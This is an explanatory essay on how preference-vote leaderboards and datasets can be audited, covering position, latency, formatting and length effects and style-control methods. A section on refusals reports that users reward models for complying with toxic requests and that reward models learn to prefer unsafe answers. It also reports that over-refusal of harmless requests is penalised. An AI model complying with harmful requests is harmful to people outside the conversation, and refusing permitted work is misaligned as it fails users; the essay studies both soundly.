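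Adjusting for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to third. That adjustment could be a mistake, because a model that reasons for longer may keep users waiting but also write a better answer, so removing the effect of the wait may remove part of a real improvement. The GPT-5 results also make it doubtful that users reward waiting in itself, because larger reasoning budgets usually mean longer waits and the largest one ranked lowest. A platform could settle the question by holding back finished answers for a few seconds at random, which would make the delay unrelated to the quality of the answer.

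Two answers can also look different because of how a platform processes their text. Many models write in Markdown, where symbols such as asterisks become bold text or bullet points on the screen. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not use Markdown consistently through the API, and it showed their output without asking for better formatting. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Part of its low rank may therefore reflect Scale AI's setup, since an instruction to format its answers might have raised its score. An auditor can't determine from the saved text alone whether users saw formatted headings or raw number signs.

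A similar problem can arise if a platform shows one model's reasoning and hides the other's. Users then have more to read from one model and perhaps a reason to trust it more. The visible reasoning may also help them guess which model they are reading. The auditor needs to know what users saw as well as what each model produced.

Like Arena, SEAL Showdown hides the models' names until the user votes. An answer may still reveal the model's name, and regular users may recognise its style. An auditor can search the answers for model names and recalculate the ranking without the comparisons that contain them.

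Users are especially likely to recognize a model on SEAL Showdown, because one of the two answers always comes from the model they were already talking to. Scale AI includes a term in its ranking calculation for any advantage this gives, but the term is the same for every model, so it cannot fully correct the ranking if one model has especially loyal users.

### What the user can check

A user who only reads two programs has to guess how they will run. BigCodeArena runs both and shows the results, so someone who asks for a photo gallery gets two web pages to click through. Users can also edit the code and run it again. Over five months in 2025, the platform gathered about 14,000 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues based their ranking on 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which code had been run.

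They then gave 15 AI models the same conversations and asked them to pick the better answer or call a tie. Thirteen of the 15 agreed with the human votes more often when they could also see the results of running the code, such as error messages or screenshots. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The other two were InternVL3 models, and their agreement fell by 7.9 and 10.5 percentage points.

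The improvement suggests that the human votes depended partly on things that are hard to see in the code. It does not show how much running the code changed those votes, because no group of users voted without running it. A comparison with Arena's ranking would not show this either, because BigCodeArena recruited volunteers with programming experience and gave them instructions. A direct test would let a random half of the users run the code and compare their votes with those of the other half.

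Running the code also lets a program's appearance influence votes. A web page with pleasant colours may beat one whose forms work better. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the execution results, its agreement with users rose by 16.8 percentage points on diagrams but only 5.9 on problem-solving tasks. Diagrams are easier to judge by eye, so the difference does not prove that users voted on looks. BigCodeArena also lets users rate correctness, efficiency and visual design separately. These ratings can help an auditor find votes where the better-looking program won even though the user thought the other was more correct.

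A program may also fail because the platform lacks the software it needs. Zhuo and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking using only pairs that ran in the same environment, and again using only pairs in the same programming language. The order of the models stayed broadly the same.

SEAL Showdown gives users a different advantage, because they vote on questions that come up in their own use of the chatbot. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voters are unpaid contributors to Scale AI who get free access to the models. The application occasionally asks them to compare two answers, then continues the conversation with the one they prefer. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts have little influence.

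Someone who needs an answer may notice that it misses the point, while a person testing the model with an invented question would not. But even users who need the answer vote before trying the advice, such as instructions for descaling a kettle. Users can also skip a comparison before seeing the answers, and those in a hurry may do so more often, which would leave the ranking with too few votes from people who value a quick answer.

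To test whether ordinary use explained GPT-5's low rank, Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts for comparing it with other models. GPT-5 won fewer than half of its votes against 11 of 12 opponents, and 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each result came from 55 to 84 comparisons, so the three results closest to 50% (45%, 46% and 53%) could easily be due to chance. The clear losses suggest that GPT-5's low rank did not depend only on users voting in the middle of their own conversations. Both tests used the API version of the model, so a problem with that version could still explain the low rank.

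### What the dataset must record

These checks depend on details that many datasets leave out. Bakshi and colleagues could test the effect of similar wording only on Arena's smaller releases, because the log of 1.8 million votes does not include the answers. An auditor needs the following information for each comparison:

| What to record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date, and whether the answer came through an API or a chat website | Whether one name covers several models |
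| System prompt, decoding settings, reasoning budget and available tools | Whether each model ran as its intended users would run it |
| How the platform chose the pair, and which models are related | Whether some pairs are overrepresented, and whether ratings predict the odds between relatives |
| The side on which each answer appeared | Position bias and faults in the randomisation |
| When each answer started and finished, and when the user saw it | Whether speed is associated with winning |
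| The original text, its appearance on screen, and any visible reasoning | Whether one model had a display advantage |
| Earlier turns, the model that wrote them, and when the names became visible | Whether the user could recognise a model |
| The voting options, the choice, and any ties or skipped comparisons | Whether the treatment of ties or missing votes affects the result |
| Whether the user ran the code or opened a source, and any errors | What the user could have known when voting |

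The settings have to be recorded for each answer, because a platform may let users change them. For example, BigCodeArena uses a temperature of 0.7 by default, but users can choose another value. A single description of the platform's settings would then be wrong for some votes.

Scale AI withholds the preference data behind its ranking so that developers cannot tailor their models to it, but this also prevents independent auditors from repeating its analysis. Most of the information in the table contains no private conversation, so a platform could publish which side each answer appeared on, the loading times and the model settings without releasing the text. Outsiders could then check for position bias and measure the association between speed and winning, although they would still need the answers to study wording or formatting.

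## Finding which features of an answer a dataset rewards

Once an auditor knows what users asked and saw, they can look for what won votes by picking a feature, such as length or politeness, and checking whether answers with more of it win more often. This method can only find features the auditor has thought of. Few people would guess that mentioning sustainability loses votes, but in one large dataset it lowers an answer's chance of winning more than almost any other feature.

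A language model can instead suggest why users preferred an answer. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 Arena comparisons and asked why the user might have preferred the winner. They merged its 4,469 suggestions into 21 categories, led by clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). When 50 people saw some of the comparisons, they accepted GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they hadn't cast the original votes, so they could only confirm that a reason sounded plausible. Because GPT-4o was told which answer had won, it may also have given a respectable reason, such as clarity, when the user actually preferred the answer for writing the obscene story they requested.

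Movva and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the differences between answers before they look at the votes.

### From two answers to a short list of differences

The method starts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's:

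$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$$

Much of what the answers share, such as their topic, cancels out. The remaining numbers describe how the answers differ, but people can't interpret them directly. Movva and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each list of numbers and then approximately rebuilds it. The network has 32 features but can use only about four per pair, so it rebuilds the lists most accurately when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. If answer A refuses a request and answer B grants it under neat headings, a refusal feature might be positive and a formatting feature negative, while most of the others would be zero.

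The features come without names. For each one, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and asked how the answers differed. They then gave the description to a smaller model, which picked the answer that fitted it better in each of 300 other pairs. If the description was good, these choices should correlate with the feature's values. They tested five descriptions per feature this way, kept the one with the highest correlation, and dropped the feature if that correlation could be due to chance.

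Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed the test, compared with 4.9 when principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, replaced the autoencoder. A description can pass without being precise. The average correlation was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading pairs with high and low values of a feature before relying on its name.

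These steps require no votes, so a developer can use them to check whether the answers differ in the ways that matter to the project before paying anyone to compare them.

### How sampling decides which preferences can appear

The features found so far reflect only the preferences that the dataset can measure, which depend on how its answers differ. PRISM's answers were sampled independently and often differ in whether they engage with the topic. On abortion, for example, one answer gives information and the other declines to. Community Alignment's answers, which one model wrote together, differ in content, such as whether they suggest luxury or budget travel. Researchers can therefore learn little about preferences for luxury travel from PRISM's votes, or about refusals from Community Alignment's.

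The two datasets also differ in their annotators and models, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that sampling made the difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about whether answers should reflect traditional or secular values, and whether they should stress security or self-expression. But when they sampled four answers independently from a model, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that stressed security. Asking the model to write four answers with "diverse values" in a single response raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

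A grieving person who wants comfort from their faith can't express that preference if all the answers are secular. Zhang and colleagues found that several common training methods failed to teach models such preferences from PRISM's answers. The methods did much better when a single model had written the answers together, so adding more models is a poor substitute for asking for different answers.

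Asking a model for diverse answers can also create misleading preferences. In Community Alignment, annotators tend to reject answers that emphasise sustainability, although 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer put sustainable fashion first. The instruction to express diverse values probably produced many such answers. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions.

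### What the votes reward

To find the expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, which predicts the winner from that feature and the difference in length:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here *z*<sub>j</sub> is the value of feature *j*, ℓ<sub>Δ</sub> is the difference in word count, and σ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient β<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the feature predicts the winner, holding length constant.

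Each effect is the difference between an answer's predicted win rate when it has more of a feature than its rival and when it has less. In Arena data, refusing has an effect of −31 percentage points. At equal length, the refusing answer therefore wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%, so the refusing answer's win rate is 15.5 points below 50%, not 31. The table converts the other effects in the same way.

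| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Approximate win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% | 16% |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% | 22% |
| Arena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 59.5% | 45% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 43% | 9% |
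| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% | 13% |

On the chess rating scale, the refusal effect is about 111 points and the Markdown effect about 67. The effects can't be added together, because each comes from a separate regression and the features overlap. For example, refusals are often also cautiously worded.

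Only seven of the 22 features that Movva and colleagues could describe in the Arena data predicted votes. Asking a clarifying question before answering, for example, had no clear effect (−4 points).

Annotators can also disagree about a feature even when the average preference is strong. Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each feature's effect for individual annotators. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied the most, and an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. It also varied with age, education and gender. This variation looks more like taste than error, and a developer could adapt formatting to each user without changing the politics or values in the answers. Adjusting this one feature for an annotator, based on 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other votes by only about 1%.

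### Pooling datasets that disagree

Features differ between datasets, so Movva and colleagues also had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, while in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of all. Reddit users reward answers that stress harms and drawbacks, but Community Alignment's annotators penalise them.

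When a developer pools such data, the mixing ratio can determine how the reward model treats refusals, even if the developer chose that ratio for some other reason. In HH-RLHF, the more cautious answer to a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of the time against an answer that engages with the request. If a developer combines these pairs with an equal number of Arena pairs in which one answer refuses, refusals win about 46% of the time. A reward model trained on this mix could learn a mild penalty for refusals that matches neither group of voters' preferences. If Arena supplied less than about 31% of the pairs, refusals would win more often than they lost.

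This calculation is cruder than real training. Arena's refusal feature includes some refusals of harmless requests, and a reward model reads the prompt, so it could learn one rule for recipes and another for poisons. But if two datasets contain opposite votes on similar prompts, the standard method cannot represent the disagreement and fits a compromise between the two sets of votes.

### Relabelling votes against refusals

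Movva and colleagues looked at the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, often for sexual content, and the other had usually complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. This preference may explain why earlier research found that training on Arena data makes models less safe.

To test a remedy, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on the Arena votes. They then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, which made the refusal the winner in nearly all of them, and trained the reward model again. They left the answers and all other votes unchanged. The two Arena releases they used contain roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so they changed only a small fraction of the labels.

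Movva and colleagues tested both versions of the reward model on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark on which a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four in most categories. Random guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 8.9% on safety, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 labels were swapped, it scored 46.2%, about five times as high. The 37% gain they report is therefore in percentage points.

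Accuracy on the benchmark's categories other than safety stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval, which rules out a large loss but not a small one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists these categories as factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following and ties (questions with several correct answers).

The relabelled model still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the safety cases. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it does not show how a chatbot trained with it would behave. A developer would also need to test that chatbot on harmless requests, because a reward model that has learned to favour refusals might encourage unnecessary ones.

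The same swap changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains 112 points and overtakes Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick falls five places, and the ratings of 16 of the 30 models change by at least 50 points. Newer models with high ratings tend to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often. The full leaderboard would probably change less, because Movva and colleagues left out most maths and coding questions, where refusals are likely to be rarer.

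### How far to trust the features

To see how much the features explain, Movva and colleagues used them to predict votes and compared their accuracy with that of reward models trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random pair that answer A won than to one that A lost. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over guessing.

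That average combines very different results, since the features achieved 93% of the improvement on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor can therefore treat the Arena list as a nearly complete account of what this kind of reward model could learn there, but the HH-RLHF list omits much of what predicts votes. Even the reward models fail to predict many votes. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by the research recruitment company Prolific, similarly found that preference prediction levels off at 66% on the company's own set of more than 100,000 comparisons.

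Part of the gap may come from the method comparing only the answers, not the prompts. "I can't help with that" reads much the same whether the request was harmful or harmless. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness may dominate those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore can't show whether voters prefer a neatly formatted wrong answer to a maths question over a plain correct one.

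The short descriptions of features can also mislead. The feature called "refuses user's request" is active in 16% of Arena pairs, but a language model that Movva and colleagues used to look for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. Unless the model missed many, at least two fifths of the pairs with the feature contain no explicit refusal. The effect of −31 points is therefore an average over a broader set of pairs than the name suggests. This problem affects the thousand relabelled pairs less because they have the highest values for the feature.

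Annotators' own explanations also suggest that the features capture real reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the matching, but the difference is clear.

These effects are correlations. The regression adjusts for length but not for which model wrote the answer, so some of Markdown's 19-point advantage may come from stronger models' better content. Adjusting for length can also remove part of a real effect, since users may dislike refusals partly because they are short. Movva and colleagues found that users' preference against answers that avoid sexual content remained after removing every pair with an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain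 it.

### Are votes against refusals mistakes?

The votes against refusals that Movva and colleagues call misaligned may be sincere preferences, as when someone asks for an explicit story and picks the model that writes it. Such a vote accurately measures immediate user satisfaction, but it isn't enough to judge safety, because harm from a dangerous answer may fall on people who never saw the comparison. A developer who swaps the label is overruling the user, which may be justified but is a policy decision. The swap corrects a measurement error only if the vote was meant to measure safety.

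Refusals can also confound a leaderboard's ranking when every vote is sincere. A model may get a low rating because it refuses more often, and a reader may take that rating as a sign of poor writing or reasoning.

In other cases the vote against a refusal is correct by almost any standard, as when a model won't explain how to kill a Python process. The vote alone doesn't separate such refusals from justified ones, and users may judge both harshly. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, and the user's intent for only 0.04%. People rated direct refusals far below full compliance. An auditor therefore has to look at the request. *WildReward* uses a language model to sort refusals in chat logs into justified and false ones, according to whether the request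 was harmful.

How a model refuses also matters. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, or made-up answers. If the target is accuracy, a vote that follows this preference rewards the wrong answer. But where refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Some votes against refusals may therefore be reasonable complaints about the lack of an explanation, and a developer who swaps the labels on all votes against refusals would teach the reward model that refusing without an explanation is good enough.

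### Letting people correct the explanation

Voters could settle some of these questions themselves if they could see what a model had inferred from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that shows them this. For many pairs of options, a language model lists reasons to choose each one and condenses these reasons into 10 to 15 dimensions, such as public versus private for moral dilemmas. The system then finds a direction in the embeddings that matches each dimension. After each choice, it shows the person the inferred preferences in plain language, and the person can confirm, remove or change them.

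They tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. A preference model limited to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than one using random directions, and people's corrections improved the predictions further. Someone who voted against a refusal could use a similar system to say that the tone was the problem. But people don't always know why they chose something, and a user who wanted a harmful answer has little reason to admit it.

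The method may also work less well for chatbots, for which Wojtowicz and colleagues ran no experiment with people. The named dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. Because that figure measures variation in the answers rather than in votes, the dimensions could still predict votes well if users care about only a few of the differences between answers.

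Another approach builds readable features into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o label such features, one of which responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features from inside a language model to tell true answers from false ones. The selected features include one for untrue remarks and one for jokes and pranks. Jokes may often be false in the training data, but a reward model that relies on the joke feature could give a true answer a lower score because it is funny.

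## Measuring the effect of length and formatting on votes

Movva and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage formatted answers have on Arena comes from better models happening to use formatting. Style control adds presentation features to the Bradley–Terry model, which adjusts for the language model and the presentation at the same time.

### How Arena introduced style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024 to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. The ordinary model predicts a vote from the two models' coefficients, ξ. Style control adds a term for each presentation feature:

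$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The four *z* values are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ measures how strongly its corresponding difference predicts the vote. The software estimates the ratings and the γ values together from the votes. A model's adjusted rating estimates how it would do against rivals whose answers matched its own on all four features.

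For a feature *f*, such as the number of tokens, the difference is relative to the total in both answers:

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

The length fraction is the difference between two answers' token counts divided by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Normalising then rescales the fractions so that one unit is a standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers on the platform. The same formula works less well for features that many answers lack, such as headers. Two headers against none gives 1, and so does twenty against none. If neither answer has a header, the formula divides zero by zero, so the analyst has to set the result to zero.

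LMSYS fitted the model with length alone, with the Markdown features alone, and with both:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

With all four features in the model, length clearly had the largest effect. An answer that was one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 43 Elo points. An increase of one standard deviation in lists added about 5 points. The effect of lists had looked more than three times as large before LMSYS added length to the model, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

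Some models moved a long way in the ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

LMSYS names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and moved from fourth to third on harder prompts. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the Markdown control than from the length control, even though length has the larger coefficient. How far a model's rating moves also depends on how much its answers differ from its opponents', so even a weak preference can greatly change the rating of a model with unusual formatting.

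### Later versions and what Arena does now

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the analysis. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

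Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones. But very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which a preference for positive tone does not easily explain. One possible reason is that a very negative answer can also be correct. In LMArena's example, a user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replied that the question was nonsense. A vote for that answer could reflect its dismissive tone or its accuracy.

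Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company made the standard Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. An analyst should therefore re-estimate the style coefficients for each type of task.

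Arena also uses extra terms to correct for things other than style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it added a term to the calculation for each bias.

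Scale AI found a strong link between length and votes on SEAL Showdown too. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the platform.

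### The compar:IA study

The most detailed analysis of this kind uses French votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons of 116 models on compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They excluded ties and removed any hidden reasoning that the platform had marked as such. In the 11% of cases where the conversation continued after the vote, they also removed everything the user could not yet have seen when voting.

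The researchers counted the headers, list items, bold text, code blocks and emoji in each answer. They then fitted the votes using each feature alone and all five together, and included a rating for each model in every fit.

| Feature | Change in win odds, fitted alone | Change in win odds, all five together |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% |
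| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation between the answers, which is much more than a single bold phrase. Multiplying the win odds by 1.19 adds 400 × log₁₀ 1.19, or about 30 rating points. If two models are otherwise equal, the answer with more bold text has odds of 1.19 to 1, so it wins 54% of the time. Bold text would decide few individual votes, but a model that uses it in nearly every answer could gain several places in a crowded part of the leaderboard.

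Model A won 49.94% of the comparisons, so position had no clear effect. Restricting the analysis to randomly chosen pairs made little difference, and the estimate for bold was 20.2%.

### Why the estimate for bold text shrinks

Zilinskas and colleagues next added length and measures of language, such as readability and variety of vocabulary. Some answers lacked one of these measurements, which left 127,092 comparisons. The estimate for bold fell again:

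| What the model includes besides bold | Comparisons | Change in win odds | Rating points | Win rate between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 137,113 | +27.0% | 42 | 55.9% |
| Other formatting | 137,113 | +19.0% | 30 | 54.3% |
| Other formatting | 127,092 | +20.4% | 32 | 54.6% |
| Other formatting, length and language | 127,092 | +11.0% | 18 | 52.6% |

The two middle rows use the same features, so the difference between them comes only from the missing comparisons. Adding length and language accounts for the fall from 20.4% to 11.0%.

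Answers with more bold text usually also have more headings, lists and words. If voters like any of those, an analysis of bold alone will attribute that preference to bold. Suppose that one standard deviation more bold and one standard deviation more length each add 0.10 to the log-odds of winning, and that an answer with one standard deviation more bold is typically 0.6 standard deviations longer. An analyst who measures only bold will estimate its effect at about 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16, or 17% higher odds of winning, while one who measures both features will estimate it at 0.10, or about 11%.

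Even the smallest estimate may overstate the effect of bold text. If correct answers also tend to use more bold, controlling for correctness could shrink the estimate further. And when several features nearly always occur together, few votes help separate their effects. Zilinskas and colleagues call bold one of the two features whose estimates change least, but its estimate still nearly halves when length and language are added to the model.

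This overlap also explains why length seems less important on compar:IA than on Arena. In the full model, an answer one standard deviation longer has only 8.3% higher odds of winning. But when Zilinskas and colleagues first added length to the formatting features, it had the largest coefficient of any feature. The coefficient shrank when they added language measures that depend on length. One of these is the share of different words in an answer, which falls as the answer gets longer because words such as "the" recur. Its estimate of −26.3% may therefore include part of the effect of length.

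The scaling of the features also matters. Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in tokens, so an extra 100 tokens counts the same in a short answer as in a long one. Their own results suggest that voters respond more to length when answers are short. When they split the comparisons by length, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Arena's fraction allows for this, since 100 extra tokens are a larger relative change to a short answer. The coefficients from the two platforms are therefore not comparable, and the compar:IA results don't contradict Arena's finding that length dominates.

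### Varied vocabulary and longer conversations

The other feature with a steady estimate is variety of vocabulary. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the average share of distinct words in every stretch of 50 words, so that long answers weren't penalised. In the full model, an increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 rating points. The estimate was still between 11.7% and 13.3% when they used another measure of variety, left out common function words, or left out capitalised words to exclude most names.

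Varied vocabulary may simply reflect a more specific answer. A reply about a leaking tap that mentions the washer, the valve seat and the stopcock uses more different words than one that repeats "the part", and is also more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore avoid calling the measure "richness".

About 89% of the votes came after a single user message. In those conversations, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in longer ones. (This calculation caps extreme differences, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 19% above.) After controlling for length and language, the estimates were 15.8% and 3.1%. The estimate for varied vocabulary changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

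Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help people find the main points when they know little else about the two models. After several turns, users have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so formatting may influence their votes less. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder tasks or have found the first answers disappointing. These differences could also explain a weaker effect of formatting in longer conversations.

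The effect of formatting also depends on the task, although the evidence is rougher because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts by keywords, which left about a third unclassified. Code blocks had a near-zero average effect, but they were associated with 13.1% higher win odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold had a positive estimate for every type of task except translation, where the result was too uncertain to show a direction. It makes sense that bold would help least there, because someone who wants a letter translated doesn't need added emphasis.

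### Which models move

Ratings adjusted for formatting alone have a correlation of 0.985 with the unadjusted ratings, but some models still change rank substantially. Mistral Large 2512 falls from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small 2603 from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also includes length and language, 36 of the 116 models move by at least ten ranks, and GPT-5.3 gains 43 places.

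These moves make the changes in ratings look larger than they are. The adjustment for formatting reverses the predicted winner in only 5.3% of comparisons, but it affects ranks this much because many models have similar ratings. The presentation features also improve predictions of individual votes only slightly. A model with formatting terms predicted 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, compared with 64.2% for the full version.

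compar:IA's public leaderboard uses style control by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more believable, but their expectations come from other evaluations and don't prove that the adjustment is right. It also produces surprises of its own. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, ranks 4th with or without style control, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from 15th to 27th.

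### When an adjustment removes quality

Answer length is a mediator, a step between cause and effect: the model affects how long the answer is, and the length then influences the vote. Age plays a different role in a study of smoking and disease. It affects both who smokes and who falls ill, so such studies usually adjust for it. Length can still be a confound on a leaderboard, but adjusting for it may also remove part of what makes a model good.

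For example, suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One model answers yes. A second model's answer is longer because it adds an exception for people with kidney disease and explains which symptoms to watch for. A third model reaches the same length by repeating the question and wishing the user well. The regression includes only the number of tokens, so it deducts as much for the warning as for the padding. At Arena's 2024 coefficient, a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer loses about 43 points, regardless of what the extra text contains.

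This problem remains even when the software includes a rating for every model. The software then estimates the effect of length from cases where a model writes more than it usually does against a given opponent. A model may write more in those cases because it has more relevant information, and win because of that information. The length coefficient would include that advantage, and the software would apply it to every model that writes long answers. LMSYS acknowledged a similar problem with step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

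The adjustment can also remove too little. It covers only the features the analyst has measured, so a model that wins votes by flattering people keeps that advantage. Counting bold phrases also doesn't distinguish a bolded deadline from a bolded random adjective. The adjusted rating therefore doesn't measure substance alone, and a model's true quality may lie outside the range between its raw and adjusted ratings.

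### The question behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) described length as a mediator and asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. That win rate measures the model's controlled direct effect, which is the effect of switching models while length stays fixed.

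To estimate it, they fitted this formula, where *m* is the model, *b* the baseline and *x* the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

The θ terms represent the models' general strength, Δ is the difference in length, *s* is its standard deviation, and *d*<sub>x</sub> accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so further length matters less and less. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and recalculated the win rate.

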